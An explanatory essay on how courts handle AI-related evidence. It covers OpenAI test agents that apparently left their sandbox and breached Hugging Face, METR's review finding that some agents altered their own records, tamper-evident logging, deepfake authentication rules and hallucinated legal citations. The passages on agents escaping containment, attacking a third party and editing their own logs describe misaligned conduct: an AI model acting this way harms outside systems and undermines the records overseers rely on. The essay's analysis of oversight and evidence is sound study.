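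Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty from the federal regulator in September 2024. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that postpones prosecution for three years. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Officials relied on the company's description of a recording, and the description omitted the most important fact. Nobody had to alter a log for this to happen. A duty to keep records would not have helped the officials much, because they needed the raw video and enough time to watch it without a company representative presenting it.

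### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI held many of the crucial records of a security breach but did not realise that it had anything to investigate. It was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from those tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

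OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach, the day after a security alert led it to investigate its own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files they had preserved from an account at an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

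The match was good evidence because the two companies had kept their records separately. Hugging Face's logs alone were less informative. Its team had begun to suspect an autonomous AI agent before OpenAI came forward, according to Losey, but they would not have known from that whose agent it was.

OpenAI had some of the evidence much earlier. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools flagged odd network activity, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The company had the records but did not see what they meant, and it now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

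#### The outside investigation

The outside investigation that OpenAI allowed gives some idea of what a court-appointed expert might face. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

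OpenAI set the review's scope, including the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in a summary that it also did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or of its internal investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

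They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also admitted considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. A court-appointed expert would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The selection of transcripts shows how easily a partial record can be mistaken for a full one. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, it gave them a broader selection of 1,196, some of which they already had. To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent action behind each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90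 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. This check is useful, but it still relied on OpenAI, which had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

Nobody could read all the records in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators called these tools "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The tools also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no specific sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

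A court would want to know at least as much as the investigators did, including some things they could not publish. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR described the instructions in general terms. The exact wording could matter a great deal in a lawsuit because it would help show whether an agent had exceeded its instructions.

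#### Whether agents tamper with their records

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that METR found some agents had altered parts of their own records on a small scale, and that OpenAI said this did not affect the records its automated reviewers saw.

An earlier catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

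That is somewhat reassuring, but successful erasure might leave no evidence, so a catalogue of known incidents could miss it. METR also relied largely on what companies had chosen to publish. For now, investigators seem to have more trouble with records that are missing, too numerous or controlled by companies than with agents that hide what they did. This could change as agents become more capable.

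### Legal duties to keep and hand over records

US lawyers call it spoliation when a party loses or destroys evidence that it had a duty to keep. For electronic records in federal civil cases, the main rule is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e). It applies only if the party should have kept the information for a current or expected lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may do what is necessary to cure that harm. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

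In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom applied a different part of Rule 37, which covers disobeying orders to produce evidence, and the data had survived anyway. The claimants might have fared worse if both copies had disappeared. To get the strongest remedies, they would have had to prove that the defendant intended to deprive them of the data, and Bloom did not find enough evidence even of wilful withholding.

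The duty to preserve records can also begin too late. Suppose the water plant's controller deletes sensor readings after 30 days, and investigators trace the illnesses to the water on day 45. If the company had no reason to expect a lawsuit before then, it broke no duty under the rule by letting the readings be deleted.

The rule also works poorly when an agent deletes something on its own initiative. The severe remedies depend on what the *party* intended, and an AI system cannot be a party. The company could argue that it never wanted the log to disappear. A court might still find that the company failed to take reasonable steps, for example by letting the agent edit its own log, but that finding would allow only measures to cure the harm. If the log was the only good evidence of the dose, the harm may be impossible to cure.

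The European Union's revised product liability directive depends less on intent. Article 9 protects trade secrets and limits court-ordered disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, but it also lets the court require the defendant to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form. US claimants sometimes need the same help. In a different Florida crash case, a state judge sanctioned Tesla for handing over test documents late and in a format "virtually useless to the plaintiffs", as Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*.

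Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this type of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume causation too. If claimants still face excessive technical or scientific difficulty after disclosure, they need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

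A disclosure order can't produce a log that nobody made, but the directive partly addresses this. Under its preamble, leaving out a legally required logging function counts as breaching a safety requirement. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, to be able to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would cover the 45 days in the example above.

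These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. If a new dosing system poisoned a European town in mid-2027, the victims could use the new liability directive, but the AI Act would not yet require the system to keep a log.

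### When records are false

Presumptions work best when a company withholds evidence. A company that expects to lose the case if it produces its log gains little by withholding it if the court would then presume a defect.

A false log is different, because the company can hand it over and appear to have complied. Suppose the plant's log falsely shows that the agent ordered the normal dose. The company has disclosed its evidence, so the court can't base a presumption on a failure to disclose. The victims may still seek a presumption by arguing that 400 illnesses point to an obvious malfunction. But the company can offer the false log to rebut it, so the rule helps the victims less than it seems to. Rule 37(e) doesn't help while everyone believes the log, because nobody thinks anything is missing.

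The victims need evidence other than the log, from a source the company does not control. If the supplier's invoices show far more of the chemical than the log accounts for, the company has to explain where the rest went. If the court stops believing the log, the company also loses its rebuttal, and the presumption helps the victims again.

Yao proposes requiring whoever controls the logging to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, approvals, permissions and the state of the system, which might catch some false records. He would treat missing, selectively designed or self-serving logs as evidence of a defective design. A court could then infer that the missing facts were unfavourable, or make the company disprove the claim.

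The proposal is strongest if the court examines how the company kept the log before examining its contents. The victims could then point out that the agent had permission to rewrite its own entries, which is much easier to prove than that it actually rewrote one. A company with an accurate but badly designed log would sometimes lose under this rule. That seems defensible if good logging is cheap and only the company could have provided it. It is harder to justify for a small business that bought its agent from somebody else, which is perhaps why Yao places the duty on whoever controls the logging.

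### Outside custody and tamper-evident storage

The simplest protection is for someone else to hold a copy of the records. The Florida Highway Patrol did this more or less by accident when it had the car's computers, but it took them to Tesla to be read. A custodian such as a regulator, an insurer or an independent auditor needs to be able to read the records as well as store them, and it needs to receive its copies early, before anybody knows there will be a dispute.

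Companies can reasonably object to handing over all their records, because transcripts may contain customers' private conversations and trade secrets, and the volume can be enormous. Tamper-evident storage avoids much of this problem by letting the custodian hold a short fingerprint of the records instead of the records themselves.

A mathematical procedure called a hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the text gives a completely different string. The log's software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

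fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, a change to entry 500 also changes the fingerprint of entry 501 and every later one. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company sends the latest fingerprint to the custodian at regular intervals. Suppose the water plant does this every hour. If anyone changes the 3:10 entry after the 4:00 fingerprint has gone out, an investigator who recalculates the chain will get a different result from the custodian's. She won't detect a change made at 3:40, because the custodian doesn't yet have a fingerprint that covers the entry. Sending fingerprints more often shortens the time in which an entry can be changed undetected.

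A matching fingerprint shows that the log has not changed since the company sent it. This may help when the court tests whether the log is genuine, but it doesn't show that the entries were true. The fingerprint would still match if a broken sensor had produced wrong readings, or if an agent that writes its own log had entered a false dose. The part of the system that records an action should therefore be separate from the part that takes it. At the water plant, a meter on the pump that the agent can't write to could measure the dose and send its readings straight to the custodian.

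## Testing whether exhibits are genuine

Few exhibits have a fingerprint that an outsider has held since the events in question. Suppose the water company offers a security-camera video in which a stranger opens the chemical valve by hand at 3 a.m. If the video is genuine, the company can argue that a saboteur, not the dosing agent, poisoned the town. If somebody made the video with an AI generator, it is synthetic evidence and could defeat 400 good claims.

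Authentication means showing that an exhibit is what the party offering it says it is. For example, a company that offers a video from its own camera has to give the court some reason to believe that the camera recorded it on the night in question. In a US federal court, that reason doesn't have to be very strong.

### The ordinary test under Rule 901

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 divides the work between the judge and the jury. With the valve video, it would go roughly like this:

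1. The company states what the video is and supports the claim. The night manager might testify that he recognises the valve room, or a technician might explain that the camera system produces accurate recordings.
2. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find that the video is genuine. She doesn't have to believe it herself.
3. If a jury could, she normally lets the jurors see it. The victims can still call an expert who thinks it is fake, and the jurors decide whom to believe.

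Rule 902 exempts newspapers, sealed public records and some other items from the first step, so they need no supporting witness. A judge can also exclude an exhibit on other grounds, for example because it would confuse the jury.

The company has to show very little at the second step. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) contrasts this step with the usual test for admitting evidence, under which the judge herself must find the necessary facts more likely than not. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the valve video is genuine, but can see how a sensible juror might believe the night manager. She should let the jury see the video under Rule 901, although she would exclude it under the stricter test.

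In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a settlement agreement, one side offered a recording of a phone call and the other called it a deepfake, meaning synthetic media that someone passes off as genuine. A federal court in Virginia held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. The law professor Daniel Capra criticises that reasoning in a memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. A good voice clone can fool people who know the voice, so their recognition is weak evidence once someone has made a serious claim of cloning.

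### Fakes offered as genuine

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted two videos purportedly showing a real witness, Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman in them spoke in a monotone and that her mouth did not match her words. The judge also had a genuine video of Haas, in which her accent, pauses and gestures were different.

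Another exhibit, a picture from a doorbell camera, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) also describes supposed iPhone messages whose typeface and spacing looked wrong. Metadata (descriptive information stored with a file) indicated that one video came from an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account of it required features introduced with the iPhone 15.

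Kolakowski dismissed the case and barred the plaintiffs from bringing it again. She was still suspicious of their other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to establish whether they were genuine.

To Capra, this appears to have been one of the worst deepfakes ever, and the forgers had given the judge a genuine video to compare it with. The case shows that a careful judge can catch a clumsy fake, but it is little help in estimating how many good ones go undetected. The harsh sanction may deter other litigants from submitting fakes, though mainly those who expect a judge to notice.

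False recordings did more damage in Texas, where an informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without explaining why, and no court ruled on whether the recordings were genuine. The story came out in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The published account, in a survey memo in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, does not establish that the informant used AI.

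Rule 901 could not have prevented that indictment, because the rule does not apply to grand juries. Nor does it apply when an insurer settles a claim after seeing a fake photograph, or when a regulator drops an inquiry. If the water company showed its valve video to an investigator in the first week, the investigator might start looking for a saboteur, and no court would test the video until much later, if at all.

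### Genuine recordings called fake

A party can also gain by claiming that real evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Because convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can plausibly dismiss it as fake.

Tesla's lawyers came close to this in *Huang v. Tesla*. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Model X hit a highway barrier with Autopilot on. His family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements attributed to him on Autopilot's safety. In 2023 the lawyers opposed this, arguing that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many famous people, he was often the subject of deepfakes. They did not show that these recordings were fake. Judge Evette Pennypacker objected that this argument would let famous people say what they liked in public and then avoid responsibility for it. In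 a tentative ruling, she ordered Musk to testify under oath about whether he had made the statements. Tesla settled with the family in April 2024, shortly before the trial.

The defendant in *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa sex-abuse prosecution, argued that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake. The Iowa Court of Appeals found in 2026 that he had pointed to no evidence for this and that nothing in the video suggested it. The court upheld the video's admission but treated the deepfake claim as a question for the jury. He had therefore been free to tell jurors, without evidence, that the video was fake.

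Canadian courts have rejected similar arguments. In *R. v. Flett*, which Blakes summarises, the accused asked the court to exclude Snapchat videos that showed them waving a handgun unless the prosecution proved the videos were real and unaltered. The court decided that the accused had merely raised the "spectre of AI", and relied partly on testimony that the videos matched the accused's appearance at the time of arrest.

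A claim that an exhibit is fake can take substantial work to answer even when it fails. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who was suing a Las Vegas casino said that someone had inserted words he never said into footage of him. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. The court rejected the claim based on a declaration from a police systems administrator, a report from a forensic analyst, and the judge's own viewing of the footage.

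Courts can also become too suspicious. In *Matter of M.S.*, a child-protection case from February 2026, New York's highest court voted 4–3 to reject videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The furniture in the videos matched the actual room, but the majority found this unconvincing because forgers often alter real pictures. It was also concerned that a person who had held the videos was good with technology. The dissenting judges objected that nobody had produced evidence of a deepfake, and that anyone offering a video might now have to disprove a baseless accusation of fakery. Nobody outside the case can tell whether the majority excluded a forgery or genuine evidence of abuse.

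In the water-plant case, the liar's dividend would mostly help the company. Suppose an employee filmed the control screen as the agent ordered five times the normal dose, and the victims offer his genuine video as evidence. Because the victims have to prove their case, the company doesn't need to prove that the video is fake. It may only need to leave the jurors unsure what to believe.

Judges can limit this tactic. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York threw out a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". These remedies work best when a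 lawyer raises the doubt aloud. A juror who has seen hundreds of fake videos online may have the same doubt without prompting.

### How draft Rule 901(c) would change the test

The advisory committee has studied deepfakes since 2023. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed early on that judges rather than juries should decide whether evidence is authentic. She told Law360 that the committee had dismissed her idea "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). The committee's own working draft, Rule 901(c), now moves partway toward her proposal.

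Under the draft, a party who claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate an exhibit must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that this happened. If she does, the party offering the exhibit must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Under this rule, the victims could not keep the valve video out merely by saying that anyone can fake one. They could instead offer a door log showing that nobody entered the valve room that night, or an expert's finding that the shadows fall the wrong way. The company would then need stronger evidence than the night manager's testimony that he recognizes the room. According to the committee's draft note, such testimony will ordinarily not be enough at this second stage, because the witness may sincerely believe that a fake is real. If the judge still admits the video, the victims can argue to the jury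 that it is fake.

The draft also requires reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge excuses it, so the other side has time to respond. The draft covers documents and text as well as audio and video.

It is unclear how much evidence the first stage would require, and the rule's effect depends heavily on this. The minutes attached to the report by Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, record a discussion of the question in May 2026. Furman suggested that a defendant might meet the requirement with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the trial judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If such statements are usually enough, anyone willing to swear one can force the other side to hire an expert, but if judges usually demand expert evidence, a litigant who can't afford an expert may be unable to challenge a convincing fake.

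The committee also limited the draft to generative AI. Delfino argued for this limit because a wider rule could cover ordinary tools, such as a filter that sharpens security footage. But it can be hard to distinguish clarifying an image from inventing part of it. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert whose *Forbes* article Capra's memo reproduces, accepts adjustments to contrast but not software that "unblurs" a face by making up the missing details. Someone acting in good faith could use such software on genuine security footage and produce an image of a man who doesn't exist.

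### What the judges' survey measured

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked all federal trial judges whether a litigant in their courts had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. Of these judges, 931 (45 percent) responded. Fifteen had encountered such a challenge, ten of them only once.

The researchers could trace four of the cases that these judges named. One was the Texas informant's case. In another, an expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late, so the court said little in its order about whether the exhibit was fake. The third concerned a "zoomed-in" clip, which isn't really a deepfake dispute. The researchers found no argument about evidence in the fourth file, perhaps because the parties had settled it orally.

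The survey is good evidence that federal judges rarely hear these challenges, but much weaker evidence that deepfakes are rare, because a judge who had admitted a perfect fake without objection would have answered no. It also excluded state judges, who hear most family disputes. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, has suggested that his wife could clone his voice, fake a recording of him threatening her and use it to get a restraining order. He thinks a judge would sign the order every time. Erica Yew, a California judge, said she knew of no central register where courts could report such fakes, according to press coverage that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules collected.

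Tribunals outside the ordinary courts may have a different problem. At the May meeting, a Justice Department official described a planned survey of administrative law judges, who decide matters such as disability and veterans' benefits, often for people without lawyers. One concern is that claimants could submit medical reports they wrote themselves, using AI or just a word processor.

Among judges who had never encountered a deepfake challenge, 55 percent wanted a new rule, compared with 5 of the 15 who had. Fifteen judges are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the difference doesn't suggest that encountering one challenge convinces judges that the present rules are inadequate.

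### The dispute over a new rule

Supporters mainly want a stricter test for exhibits that someone has seriously challenged. Under the present rule, a video can go to the jury because a witness recognised a face, even if a party has produced good evidence that the video is fake. Furman argues that AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, they are hard to detect, and jurors struggle to disregard a recording of someone's actions. Supporters also point out that rulemaking is slow. If the committee had published the draft for comment in 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

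Opponents doubt that the problem has arrived. Courts have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs, and knowingly offering a fake is a crime. In *Amyda* the Iowa court rejected an unsupported deepfake claim without the new rule. Ed Cheng, a law professor, expects jurors to adjust. In an essay sent to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, he argues that if fakes become common, people will stop trusting a video just because it is a video and will judge it by the witness or other source behind it.

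Capra answers that jurors may be fooled for years before they adjust. Even after they adjust, a general distrust of video would reduce the weight of genuine recordings as well as fakes. This seems right, and it matters for people whom AI systems have harmed. The employee's recording of the control screen, for example, would lose value even though nobody had given a reason to doubt it.

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented the Justice Department at the May meeting, argued that if AI fakes are undetectable, nobody can produce the evidence of fabrication that the first stage requires, so the rule would fail against the best fakes. She also worried that it would encourage parties to make deepfake claims, which would delay trials. Capra conceded the difficulty, but thought that a challenger could sometimes use the device the file came from, or the files around it, as evidence.

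His answer seems to hold only when the challenger can get access to that device. In the water case, the company owns it. The victims might need a disclosure order for the camera's recorder before they could meet the first stage, and the draft rule doesn't give them one.

After the May meeting, Furman reported that the committee did not think an amendment was warranted for now but would keep a draft ready in case it changed its mind. The committee also postponed a companion proposal, draft Rule 707, on openly acknowledged AI output. Before the next meeting, the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asked the committee to examine whether either rule was necessary and whether companies could work with them.

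The committee heard from expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026. Representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that it was getting harder to tell whether recordings were authentic, but the committee still appeared split, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026), so Rule 901 remains unchanged.

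### How well people can spot a fake

Capra defends the draft partly by arguing that judges will become better than jurors at recognising deepfakes, because they see more exhibits. In November 2026 Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier published a study that casts doubt on this. They asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated.

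The participants did slightly worse than they would have done by guessing, and the difference was statistically significant. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) gives these results by medium:

| Medium | Accuracy | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Audio | About chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
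| Video | Below chance | Rejecting genuine items as fake |
| Text | Below chance | Rejecting genuine items as fake |

People with legal training did no better than the others. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Their confidence fell after the task, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well they had done.

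With video, the participants were too ready to call real footage fake, which is the mistake a defendant hoping for a liar's dividend needs jurors to make. A juror like them might accept a cloned phone call and then reject the employee's genuine video of the control screen.

The experiment differs from a trial in ways that probably matter. Participants classified each item in isolation, whereas the judge in *Mendones* could compare a suspicious video with a genuine one of the same woman. A court can also hear from the person who made a recording, and the opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Scores below chance also depend partly on which items were chosen. A researcher who picks odd-looking real videos and smooth synthetic ones will get lower scores than one who does the opposite, and 28 items is a small sample of what a court might see.

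The study is therefore mainly evidence about one part of a court's job, forming an impression of an exhibit by looking at it or listening to it. It doesn't show that courts get authenticity wrong half the time. Some hearings, though, involve little more than forming that impression. A judge who gets an urgent request for a protective order may have one recording and one party in front of her, with nobody there to dispute the recording.

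Wang, Cerrone and Sevier conclude that the committee's drafts don't go far enough. They would apply the stricter test whenever an opponent gives a specific reason to believe that someone generated or materially altered digital evidence with AI. This requirement appears easier to satisfy than the draft's first stage, and would partly answer Shapiro's objection. Judges would then routinely consider technical checks, the file's history and expert help, without treating any single tool as decisive.

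### What a detector can add

Detection software looks for patterns that AI generators leave behind. Its results can be hard to interpret even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose that 2 percent of all exhibits are fake, and that a detector flags 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the genuine items. Out of 1,000 exhibits:

- 20 are fake, and the detector flags 18 of them;
- 980 are genuine, and the detector flags 98 of them.

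The detector has flagged 116 exhibits, and 18 of those are fake:

18 / 116 ≈ 15.5 percent

A flagged exhibit is still about 84 percent likely to be genuine, so a judge who applied the stricter test in draft Rule 901(c) and had no other information should admit it. The detector is more useful when it doesn't flag an exhibit. Only 2 of the 884 unflagged exhibits are fake, so not being flagged lowers the chance that an exhibit is fake from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent.

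Now suppose that the judge has no detector and can tell real from fake no better than a coin toss. She will suspect half of the fakes and half of the genuine exhibits, so 10 of the 500 exhibits she suspects will be fake. That is 2 percent, the same as the share of fakes among all the exhibits, so her suspicion is no evidence that an exhibit is fake, however strongly she feels it.

A flag is more reliable if the detector examines only exhibits that someone has challenged for a good reason. If 300 of 1,000 such exhibits are fake, the detector flags 270 of the fakes and 70 of the 700 genuine items, so a flagged exhibit is fake about 79 percent of the time. This is a reason to require some evidence of fakery before a court investigates. The requirement helps only if it filters out careless accusations, because otherwise challenged exhibits will be fake about as rarely as any others.

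Nobody knows the real likelihood that a given video is fake. An expert who tells a jury that a video has an "86 percent likelihood" of being fake may be reporting a score from detection software, which doesn't account for how common fakes are in that type of case. Compression or unusual lighting can also raise the score of a genuine video, according to an article in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

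The assumed accuracy of 90 percent may be too high outside the laboratory. Daniel writes that accuracy drops sharply on files that people have compressed and reposted, and on fakes from generators that the detector wasn't trained on. General-purpose chatbots, which a litigant who can't afford an expert might well use, have done far worse. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible watermarks from 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini failed to identify them as AI-generated 95, 92.5 and 78 percent of the time, respectively. NewsGuard's test did not cover specialist forensic tools, and newer models may do better.

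### What metadata, devices and witnesses add

Evidence from outside a picture is often more informative than the picture itself. In a short guide for judges, a group of state-court and industry experts recommends asking where an exhibit came from, who had access to it, whether anyone changed it and what else supports it. The answers tend to come from the sources below, and a capable forger can interfere with all of them to some degree.

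**Metadata** is easy to check and can expose a forger who forgets about it, as the reference to an iPhone 6 did in *Mendones*. But someone who knows what a court will look for can write in a suitable phone model, date and location, so metadata that looks right is weak evidence that an exhibit is genuine. Innocent actions, such as moving a file from one system to another, can also change metadata, so errors in it are a reason to ask questions, not proof of forgery.

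**The original device** is harder to fake convincingly. Daniel says examining it is the most reliable method he has found in more than sixteen years of work. An examiner can see a photograph among thousands of others, with sequential file numbers and records of which application created it. If someone produces a screenshot of a threatening message, the examiner can check whether the phone's message database and backups contain it.

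At the water plant, she would want the camera's recorder, not just the clip the company chose to send. If the clips before and after the intruder's visit show rain on the window and the clip of the visit doesn't, the company would have to explain the difference. But the company owns the recorder, and a person or AI agent with enough access to it could replace several hours of footage and change the file records to match. A simpler trick is to play a fake video on a good screen and film it with a real camera, whose records will correctly show that it made a new recording. An experienced examiner can often, but not always, find signs of this.

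**Provenance records** are meant to establish a file's history from the moment of capture. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera that follows the standard attaches a cryptographic record of which device took the picture, when, and what edits followed, which should make later tampering detectable. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined this or related efforts.

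Most photographs that reach courts still carry no such record, so its absence is weak evidence that a picture is fake. A valid record can show that a file hasn't changed since a certain moment, but not that the scene in front of the camera was real.

**Live witnesses** can answer questions that a file leaves open. The employee who filmed the control screen can explain why he was there and how the video got from his phone to the victims' lawyer, and the company can cross-examine him. He also risks prosecution if he lies. In *Huang*, the obvious way to establish whether Musk had said something was to ask him under oath.

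A witness can still lie, or sincerely vouch for a fake because it matches what he expected to see. An automatic camera may record an event that no one saw. The night manager can say that the room in the valve video looks like his valve room, but he was asleep at home at 3 a.m., so he knows nothing about the stranger.

The strength of corroboration also depends on which details a witness or document confirms. The majority in *M.S.* had a point about the furniture, because a forger with a few photographs of a room can reproduce it, so a match is weak evidence that the event happened. A match with something the forger could not have known or controlled is much stronger evidence. Suppose the valve video shows the stranger opening the valve for twenty minutes, but the health department's samples from the pipes show that the chemical entered the water for six hours. The video then cannot explain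 the outbreak, even if experts find no flaw in it.

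## Checking filings and expert analysis drafted by AI

Lawyers and experts interpret the exhibits for the court, and many of them now write with AI. The water company's lawyers might cite an earlier decision that excuses plant operators for faulty parts, and its engineer might submit an AI reconstruction indicating that a valve failed. Anyone can look up the decision in a few minutes, but there is no similar record for checking the reconstruction.

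### How made-up cases reach a court

A hallucinated citation is a reference to a case, quotation or source that an AI system made up or misdescribed. Language models write by continuing patterns, and legal citations follow a fixed pattern of two names, a volume, a series of reports, a page, a court and a year. A model can fill in that pattern even when the case doesn't exist.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, describes the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. Their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted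 purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Some lawyers still file AI-drafted briefs without checking them. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge, Jerry Edwards Jr, found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief. A law clerk had caught others in the first draft, but the lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Edwards fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Edwards still granted part of the motion, which shows that a filing can contain fake authority and still be right about the law.

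Specialist legal research tools search a collection of real documents before they answer, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the tools' error rate at 17 to 33 percent. Newer versions may do better. But in *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using one of these tools, and the court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal suppliers.

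### What the database counts

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company that downloaded it two days later. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States, where people representing themselves were responsible for 885 and lawyers for 587. The US lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

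Charlotin's list had only 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. It grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since, though its percentage growth seems to have slowed. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. The list can keep growing even if new cases fall, because Charlotin also adds older decisions as people find them. For the same reason, the counts for the most recent quarters may be too low.

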